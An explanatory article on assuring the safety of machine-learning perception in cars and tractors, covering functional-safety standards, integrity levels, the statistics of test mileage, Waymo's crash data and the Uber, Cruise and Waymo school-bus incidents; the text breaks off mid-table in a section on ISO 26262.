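# Safety assurance of machine learning in cars and farm machinery

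## How machines are shown to be safe, and what machine learning changes

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering in which a manufacturer gathers evidence that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use, and presents it so that somebody else can check it. Makers of presses, aircraft, cars and tractors have done some version of this for decades. Their methods share the assumption that people write down what the machine should do, build it to match, and test it against what they wrote.

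Machine learning fits that assumption badly. A machine-learning component is one whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing as rules. The usual example in vehicles is a neural network that marks the people in camera images. Such networks now run in cars, robotaxis and field machines, and in some of these machines the network's output determines whether the vehicle stops.

One such system consists of a camera on the front of a vehicle, a network trained on labelled pictures, and a brake. It must stop the vehicle when a person is in the path, who might be a pedestrian stepping off a kerb at dusk in front of a car or a worker crouching between rows of waist-high maize in front of a tractor. The component could be much the same in both, but the car passes people every few minutes while the tractor may work for days without meeting one, which matters a lot when someone asks for evidence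 that the system is safe.

### From a hazard to a safety case

The conventional way to show that a machine is safe looks similar across industries. The research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers (IFA, 2017) describes it for ISO 13849-1, the general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Carmakers follow a comparable sequence under ISO 26262, and makers of farm machinery do so under ISO 25119.

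Engineers first define the machine's limits: where it works, for how long, what people will use it for and how they might foreseeably misuse it. For a self-driving vehicle, the main limit is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which designers intend the system to work, such as place, speed, weather and light. The term comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's vocabulary for driving automation. A crude ODD for the tractor would be "dry fields, daylight, under 8 km/h".

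Next, the engineers do a hazard analysis, listing what could hurt someone if the machine had no protective devices. In our example, the obvious hazard is running a person over. If a redesign can remove the hazard, that takes priority (a machine light and slow enough to do no harm needs no detector). Otherwise, they define a safety function, meaning one whose failure can directly raise the risk of injury. Here, that function is stopping when a person is in the path. It relies on a chain made up of the camera (sensor), the computer running the network (logic) and the brakes (actuator).

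IFA's worked example is a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper. A light curtain guards the blade, and if a hand breaks the beam, the cut must stop at once. This trigger is simple because the light is either blocked or not. The camera system's trigger is "a person", which is harder to define, and that causes most of the problems discussed below.

Each safety function then needs a written specification. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary of the standard's current edition by DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella body, the designer must state, among other things, the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the function is active and the conditions for a restart. The tractor's specification might require it to start braking within half a second when a person is within ten metres ahead, stop before reaching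 them, and move again only after an operator confirms that the path is clear.

Design and testing follow, usually under a scheme called the V-model. Engineers refine the requirements down the left side of the V, from the whole vehicle to the subsystem to the individual piece of software. They then test each level against its matching requirement up the right side. The documentation provides traceability, which means that someone can follow a test result back to a requirement, and from there to the hazard that made the requirement necessary.

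The end product is a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. The top claim for the tractor would be that it stops for people in the field. Smaller claims support it, for instance that the detector reports a person at ten metres and that the brakes act in time, and test logs support those claims in turn. The detector claim is harder to establish than the brake claim, which is routine engineering.

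### What an integrity level demands

The integrity level of a safety function sets how rigorous its engineering must be. Each industry has its own scale: ASIL for cars, AgPL for farm machinery, PL (performance level, from a to e) for machinery in general, and SIL in IEC 61508, the general standard that many of the others are based on.

On the PL scale, as IFA explains, three questions determine the level that a safety function needs: whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. The paper guillotine gets the worst answer to all three, so its safety function needs PL e, the highest level. If the tractor could kill someone, few people entered the field, and anyone in danger had no realistic chance of escape, its safety function would need PL d. A real tractor would go through the AgPL scheme instead,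 but the reasoning is similar.

PL d corresponds to an average frequency of dangerous failures of at least 10⁻⁷ and less than 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. A single machine running day and night would take more than a century to reach one million hours. Engineers calculate this frequency from the expected lifetime of the parts, the share of faults that self-tests catch, the use of duplicate channels, and the chance that one cause, such as heat or dirt, disables both channels together.

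Software has no lifetime in this sense, because a bug is there from the first day and causes a failure when some input triggers it. The standard therefore requires certain practices for software, and more of them at higher levels. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain the principle that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. They counted 83 software methods in ISO 26262, from coding guidelines to test coverage metrics. This rigour substitutes for directly measuring the error rate of the finished code, which nobody does. The approach works tolerably for code that people write, but it is much less clear what rigour means for a trained model, which is a file of several million fitted numbers.

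A detector can also fail in a way that integrity levels don't measure. These levels belong to functional safety, the discipline that controls risk from faults in electrical, electronic and software systems. But a detector can overlook the crouching worker even when every part is working correctly. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a limit of the design or specification that can cause harm without any fault. If, to use invented numbers, the detector overlooks one person in a thousand for the whole length of an encounter, and the vehicle meets one person an hour, it produces 10⁻³ dangerous misses per hour. That is a thousand times the upper limit for PL d, and a calculation based on hardware faults would include none of these misses.

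In the car industry, a component that receives no safety grade (ASIL) in the hazard analysis falls under ordinary quality management, and engineers have traditionally left it out of the deeper safety analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies of perception software to argue that this is a mistake, because weaknesses in such components can still make the vehicle behave dangerously.

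### What changes when the detector is learned

#### Nobody can fully specify "person"

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Continental and other firms, tries to define what a pedestrian detector should detect. The dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs, so the paper switches to "person". The dictionary defines "person" using "human", and each definition leads to another word that needs defining. The paper concedes that any non-mathematical definition has this weakness. The problem is worse here because the concept (a human) is so far from what the system receives (a grid of pixels).

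More detail in the specification helps up to a point. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes specifying pose, movement and activity, plus whatever affects visibility within the ODD, such as lighting, clothing and how much of the body is hidden. It also calls for a detection range and limits on uncertainty for each driving situation. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building safety arguments about learned components, gives an example of a more detailed requirement: when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians "on or close to the crossing in their correct position." The 50-metre condition is testable, but "pedestrians" and "close to" are still open to interpretation.

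One response is to let the training pictures define what the system should do. Salay and Czarnecki reject a training set as a substitute for a specification, because a specification covers every possible input, including ones nobody has thought of, while a training set covers only its own examples. Delseny and colleagues, by contrast, hold that engineers must treat the dataset as part of the specification, since for some functions there may be no other way to express the intent. Engineers must therefore check the dataset for completeness and correctness, as they would any written requirement. Under either position, the manufacturer has a set of pictures that it cannot show to be complete.

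*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) observes that widely used vision networks such as YOLO still come with no specification of their errors. It proposes correcting the networks' output so that the controller that uses it stays safe despite those errors.

#### Reviewers cannot read the logic

With written code, a reviewer can read the program line by line and check what it does when a person is sitting down. A trained network has no such line to check, because its behaviour comes from a very large number of weights acting together, and no single weight represents anything a reviewer would recognise. As Salay and Czarnecki remark, everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians, so even without a specification a reviewer could spot bad logic in a detector if the logic were readable.

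To estimate the effect, they also judged whether each ISO 26262 method for verifying or testing software still applies when something is missing, and they counted "highly recommended" methods double.

| What is missing | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | 50% | 52% |
| Readable logic | 26% | 97% |

Opaque logic hardly affects testing, because a tester needs only inputs and expected outputs, but it severely limits inspection and analysis. The camera detector has both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would still apply. The scores are approximate because they depend on two researchers' judgement of what "applies" means, but the overall pattern is hard to dispute.

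#### Performance depends on how well the data match the field

If engineers can't check the detector by reading its logic, they have to rely mostly on testing, and the value of a test result depends on the images used. A detector that finds 99.9% of the people in a test set can be expected to do as well in the maize field only if the test set resembles the field in every way that affects the network, and nobody has a full list of those ways.

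Delseny and colleagues argue that a statistician who doesn't know the distribution of a population cannot prove that a sample represents it. In their example of nearly 90,000 mammograms, every image shows the same part of the body and is taken under a controlled procedure. The main sources of variation, such as age, genetics and body size, are known, so a sampler can balance them. They consider the same approach futile for a camera in an open environment unless the designers narrow the ODD severely. Farm machines have an advantage here because a fenced field in daylight varies much less than a city, but they rarely meet people and so collect few pictures of them.

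Even a representative sample can mislead, because dangerous cases are often rare and the sample will contain few of them. The data also becomes less representative as crops grow and clothing changes. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, written at the University of Warwick with the driving-software company Wayve, accept that the operating domain is too large to test exhaustively and that many safety arguments will be statistical.

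A common answer is to add a second detector. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described running several algorithms on several sensors in parallel, and said they were very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If their misses are independent, two detectors that each miss one person in a thousand would together miss one in a million. But if neither training set contains people crouching in maize, both may miss the same worker. Delseny and colleagues consider it an open challenge to show how far two learned components differ in their failures. They also discuss runtime monitors, separate mechanisms that check the component during operation and can trigger a safe response, for instance when an image looks unlike the training data. In 2021 they judged such monitors to be a research topic without guaranteed reliability.

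#### Retraining can change behaviour anywhere

An engineer who edits one branch of written code can usually work out which other parts the edit affects and repeat those tests. Retraining a neural network, however, adjusts weights that all its outputs share. If the manufacturer learns that the detector is poor at recognizing people in rain gear and retrains it with five thousand added pictures of them, the new version may be better at recognizing them but slightly worse at recognizing a child in bright sunlight. Engineers have no list of changes that would show this.

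In the same interview study, one engineer said that things that are only "slightly off" in a learned component can bring "complete degradation of the entire system" rather than the gradual decline one might expect. This is one person's account, but it matches a warning in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification because the function moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

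Some concerns about learned systems don't apply to a detector that the manufacturer trains in the factory and then freezes. Lee and colleagues write mainly about generative AI, whose behaviour varies with the prompt and whose supplier may update it without notice. A frozen detector gives the same answer to the same image and doesn't change after it is tested. Freezing solves the retraining problem only until the manufacturer wants to fix something. The cautious course is then to treat every new version as a new component and repeat all the tests.

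### Which documents bind, and which are voluntary

Several kinds of document bear on the detector, and people often call all of them "standards". Their legal force differs a great deal.

| Document | What it is | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | An act of a legislature | Yes | The EU Machinery Regulation (a law, despite its name) |
| Regulation | Rules that a government body makes under the authority of a law | Yes | California's rule that a tractor must have a driver |
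| International Standard | The core product of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, with rules or guidelines that experts agree by consensus | Voluntary, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory | ISO 13849-1 |
| Technical specification (TS) | Published while the subject is still developing, or when experts cannot yet agree on a full standard | Voluntary | ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
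| Publicly available specification (PAS) | A quick response to an urgent market need, with a maximum life of six years | Voluntary | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Technical report (TR) | Information, such as a survey of the state of the art | No, and it sets no requirements | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |

The descriptions of the four ISO types follow ISO's guide to its publications. Under the six-year limit, ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's December 2024 document on AI safety, must become a full standard or lapse by the end of 2030.

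A voluntary standard can become binding. *What you need to know about standards and the law*, from the British standards body BSI, notes that contracts and certification schemes sometimes require a standard, and that a reference in regulation can make one enforceable. Other legal links are weaker. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Standards and Regulations Summary report* (2023) distinguishes laws that merely cite a standard from laws that treat compliance with it as presumption of conformity. European machinery law does the latter. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may take another route, but they must then show compliance themselves, so most prefer to use the standard. The presumption applies only to a particular edition, and for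 the 2008 edition of ISO 13849-1 it ended on June 30, 2016.

The general machinery documents mostly do not cover learned detectors. The software section of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for AI, as DGUV points out. ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report from ISO (2021), does cover machine learning in machinery. One of its examples is a crop sprayer that recognises weeds with a neural network. The report treats this as adding no new hazard because a cab already protects the operator from the spray. Another example is a driverless factory truck that picks its own routes among people. This does add hazards, so sensors detect bystanders and slow or stop the truck. The report concludes that established risk assessment can completely address the risks, but its scope excludes safety-related sensors that use AI, such as our camera.

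The draft third edition of IEC 61508, which BSI presents as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sorts software into three technology classes by how far existing safety methods can handle it. The draft applies to class I as it stands, and to class II only with extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it allows integrity levels for the hardware that runs the software but does not cover the algorithms. The companion document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, was still a working draft in May 2024.

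Because these documents differ so much in weight, it helps to ask the same four questions of each: what the manufacturer must show, what evidence is enough, who checks it, and what remains undecided. For the camera detector under ISO 13849-1, the manufacturer must show that the safety function reaches its required performance level, using failure data for the hardware and reviews and tests of the software. Under the EU's Machinery Directive, the manufacturer can often do the checking itself where harmonised standards exist. In other cases, it may have to be done by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess products. It remains undecided how often the network is allowed to overlook a person, and how anyone would prove that it stays within that limit.

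## Robotaxis: what test mileage can prove and what crashes reveal

The most direct way to measure how often a detector overlooks people is to drive the vehicle on the road and count the misses. Robotaxi companies have done this more than anyone else. The largest, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. How much that distance proves depends on how rare the failures are.

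### How far a fleet must drive without a failure

Suppose a vehicle has dangerous failures at an average rate of p per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − p. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e⁻ᵖⁿ. An engineer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p needs a test so long that a vehicle with rate p would have only a 5% chance of finishing it cleanly. That means e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, and therefore

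n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

The unit can be miles, hours or encounters with pedestrians, as long as p uses the same one.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Their benchmark was the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By this reasoning, self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show that their own rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

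One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and more deaths would raise it further. Even a test with no deaths would show only that the vehicles are no worse than the average human driver. To estimate their actual death rate to within 20%, an engineer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

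Makers of farm machinery are in a worse position. The tractor from the previous section has a target of at most one dangerous failure per million hours, the lenient end of PL d. To show that it meets this target, its maker would need about 3 million failure-free hours. At 1,000 working hours a year, that is 3,000 machine-years, or 300 tractors working for ten years on unchanged software.

Few of those hours would test the detector, either. If someone steps into the tractor's path once every hundred hours, 3 million hours contain 30,000 encounters. The maker could stage encounters instead, but these are good evidence only if they resemble real ones, so the maker again needs representative data.

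This way of thinking comes from aviation. In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method can measure the reliability that life-critical software needs. Aircraft designers typically want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the formula above, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

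Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that engineers find and fix during testing, but they still need far too much testing. The second method is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. This achieves the promised reliability only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that at such low failure rates would take the same impossible amount of testing. The same objection applies to the pair of pedestrian detectors in the previous section.

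Others who study software reliability have reached similar conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, wrote that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the top integrity level, while another part recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

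The formula ignores everything known about the vehicle except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, argues that any developer would take abundant precautions, which justify some confidence before the first mile. It is more realistic to calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence.

As an invented example, suppose a car's death rate is either a tenth of the rate for human drivers or twice that rate, and the fleet then drives 100 million miles without a death. An engineer who started out 50% confident in the lower rate can now be 89% confident. One who started at 90% can be almost 99% confident, but that conclusion still depends heavily on whatever justified the initial 90%, which has to come from design work, analysis and testing before release. According to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove even so.

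### What Waymo's 271 million miles establish

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are the rarest. Injuries and airbag deployments happen often enough for a fleet of Waymo's size to provide some evidence about their rates.

The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and Waymo uses those reports to compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. For human drivers, it uses police-recorded crashes and traffic volumes from the areas where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash figure, because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police.

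| Outcome, to June 2026 | Crashes with driverless Waymo vehicles | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

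Waymo reported the reductions. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from its published percentages, and the intervals are calculated from the counts using a Poisson distribution. The intervals are slightly too narrow because the calculation treats the human benchmark as exact. The serious-injury interval is the widest in the table because there were so few of those crashes.

The correction for unreported injuries has little effect on the result, since the reduction would still be about 74% without it. The unit of counting matters more. Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human-driven ones. Because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, dividing the number of human crashes by the miles of all human-driven vehicles would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

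The methods have been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the crashes from Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles into eleven types and finds none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. The biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 91% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than the human benchmark (confidence interval 76% to 98%).

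Those researchers work for Waymo, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published one in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of every crash that operators of highly automated vehicles reported from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, those with a human driving, and trivial events such as a parking barrier coming down on a car.

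For each of the 736 crashes that remained, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. The answer was yes for 22%. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The size of the advantage depends on which crashes are counted and which human drivers the cars are compared with. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, cites figures from Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, over which the rate of injury crashes was 80% lower than for human drivers but the rate of police-reported crashes was only 55% lower. The IIHS study also found differences between cities, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis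 show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin the rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The 35% and 90% figures differ partly because they cover different outcomes and years. The baseline probably contributes too, since the IIHS researchers used crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive and where people crash more.

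Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Auto Service World reported that nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in reportable crashes had nobody on board, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo's answer, which seems a good one, is that airbags fire whether or not a car is occupied, and airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. Both groups of researchers, using different methods and baselines, find a large overall reduction, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

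### Why the average is a poor approval test

Cars that crash much less than people do would meet a "safer than a human driver" condition for approval, but *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) advises regulators not to rely on that condition alone. The report, from the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, found that simple comparisons of risk between automated and human-driven vehicles raise "real practical challenges" in certification. The ITF wants regulators to also compare like with like and to look at how the risk shifts between groups of people.

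Comparing like with like is difficult because the average crash rate for human drivers includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and old cars. To calculate a crash rate for sober drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles they drive, which it says is hard to work out for a particular city. Insurance claims provide some evidence about newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

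An average makes the shift in risk harder to see. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes are down by only 48% and now make up nearly half of Waymo vehicles' injury crashes. A fleet could also create a new danger for one small group while halving total injuries.

Children near schools are one such group. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. The statistics count this as one of 183 injury crashes, but NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street full of schoolchildren, which no one can determine from a crash rate.

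### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo's mileage is now almost equal to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's example, but it doesn't meet their condition of no deaths. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the human death rate also includes people who die because of somebody else's driving. The American average is a rough benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

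When robotaxis enter a new city, there is little local evidence of how safe they are. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for the Atlanta area, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet that was no safer would have none about one time in seven. None of the five places in the comparison gets much snow, so the data can't be used to judge how well the cars handle it.

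The mileage also comes from many versions of the software. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by version would leave too few for each. Pooling is sensible for judging whether the fleet as a whole has reduced crashes, but each passenger rides with one version, which may behave differently from earlier ones.

By the formula, a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers in Waymo's cities, who are in about 0.21 such crashes per million miles. That would take about seven weeks at the fleet's autumn 2025 pace, which NHTSA put at about two million miles a week. Showing the same for deaths, at the national rate, would take more than two and a half years. Waymo deployed a release across the fleet in mid-September 2025 and replaced it about two months later.

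All of this evidence comes after the public has shared the road with the software. Waymo agrees that such evidence cannot settle whether a new version is safe enough to release. The company decides that beforehand, using internal acceptance criteria and a safety case, and later uses the road data to check the process. Outsiders can make the same check only for Waymo, because no national rule requires operators to publish their mileage and its competitors disclose little or none. Teoh and colleagues therefore had to restrict their crash rates to Waymo.

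Crash rates also don't explain how failures happen, and detailed accounts of single incidents are more useful for that. Teoh and colleagues describe two of the three incidents below as enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole programmes.

### Tempe, 2018: an object that kept changing its label

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system and an employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and published its report in 2019.

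| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | The system's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
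| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gently |

The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar detected her roughly 110 metres away. Firm braking from that speed takes about 28 metres, so detection was early enough and the failure was in what the software did next.

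Each time the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each with no history of movement. When the label held briefly, the system predicted that an object labelled a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never labelled the person a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB, the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

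The braking was a separate problem. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. During that second, the system verified the hazard and the supervisor had a chance to take over. After that, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, as it did here. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The supervisor, who had been looking at a phone, took the wheel a fraction of a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

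No component had failed, so this was a functional insufficiency. The radar and lidar detected the woman, the computer ran its program, and the brakes were functional. The classifier was unreliable with a person pushing a bicycle, but an unstable label would have been much less dangerous if the surrounding code had kept the object's track and braked when the classification was uncertain. The NTSB named the inattentive supervisor as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

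### San Francisco, 2023: the right manoeuvre for a different crash

The second case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing at an intersection, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph.

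Cruise explained the second movement in its recall filing to NHTSA the following month. The software had wrongly characterised the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. It was designed to do this after a minor side impact because a car that stays in a traffic lane is a hazard to others. With a person underneath the car, the only safe response was to stay still.

The system had misinterpreted what had just happened, and a rule allowed the car to move without first establishing where the person had gone. Here too, no part had broken. A human driver who has just hit someone knows that the person must be somewhere, even when out of sight. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind.

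Cruise also estimated in the filing that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles. By the arithmetic above, a company would have to drive 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of meeting the problem at least once, even at the more frequent end of the range. Cruise could have found the problem with less effort by asking in advance what the car should do with a person under it.

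The case also exposed a weakness in the crash statistics in this section, which all start from operators' reports about their own vehicles. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the impact but left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### School buses, 2025 and 2026: a fix that may not have worked

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving past such buses after stopping for them. In one Atlanta incident described by NHTSA, a car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed the bus's crossing arm and stop arm, and came close to students who were getting off.

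NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own explanation, traces the behaviour to a software release of August 20, 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and it had caused no known trouble of this kind. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the road.

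Waymo recorded the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Its engineers identified the cause in October. A company committee approved an urgent correction on October 30, and the new software reached all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. In December Waymo declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

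According to the filing, the sensors remained fully functional throughout. The cars detected the buses, since they stopped for them, so neither a broken part nor a missed object explains what happened. Two reasonable aims conflicted, to wait for the bus and to keep out of its way. An update to a third function, not to the feature that misbehaved, changed which one prevailed. The filing doesn't specify whether the updated function was learned.

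The official record soon suggested that the correction was incomplete. On November 24, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district that listed 19 incidents, and asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that five of the violations came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that it was dealing with the problem. Because the rollout took until November 17, some of those cars may still have been running the old software.

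That cannot explain an incident on January 12, 2026, which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes in a preliminary account. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person the cars can contact for advice: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, and nobody was hurt.

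Even if the recall had completely fixed the defect it covered, it might not have prevented this incident. The car stopped and sent a reasonable query to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer. A safety assessment of the system would therefore have to include the remote staff, what they can see on their screens and how quickly they have to reply, none of which is covered by tests of the driving software alone.

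On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix in every car. NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later violations.

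Waymo responded that it has received no citation over a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This is more reassuring if its cars met many stopped school buses in those months, which included the summer holidays.

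## A battery estimator and a camera: applying the car industry's safety standards to AI

None of the three robotaxi failures began with a broken part. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with electronics and software that malfunction, so a company could have followed it carefully and still missed much of what went wrong.

The industry has since added ISO 21448 (2022), which covers designs that are dangerous even when everything works as built, and ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024), which covers AI. A carmaker with a camera-based detector needs all three standards, and much of the difficulty is in carrying a safety target from one to the next.

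### How an injury becomes a safety grade

ISO 26262 was published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. Under the standard, engineers score a malfunction in a particular driving situation on three scales.

| Score | Severity of injury | Exposure to the situation | Controllability by the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Very low probability | Simple |
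| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Low | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening, survival uncertain | Medium | Difficult or impossible |
| 4 | – | High | – |

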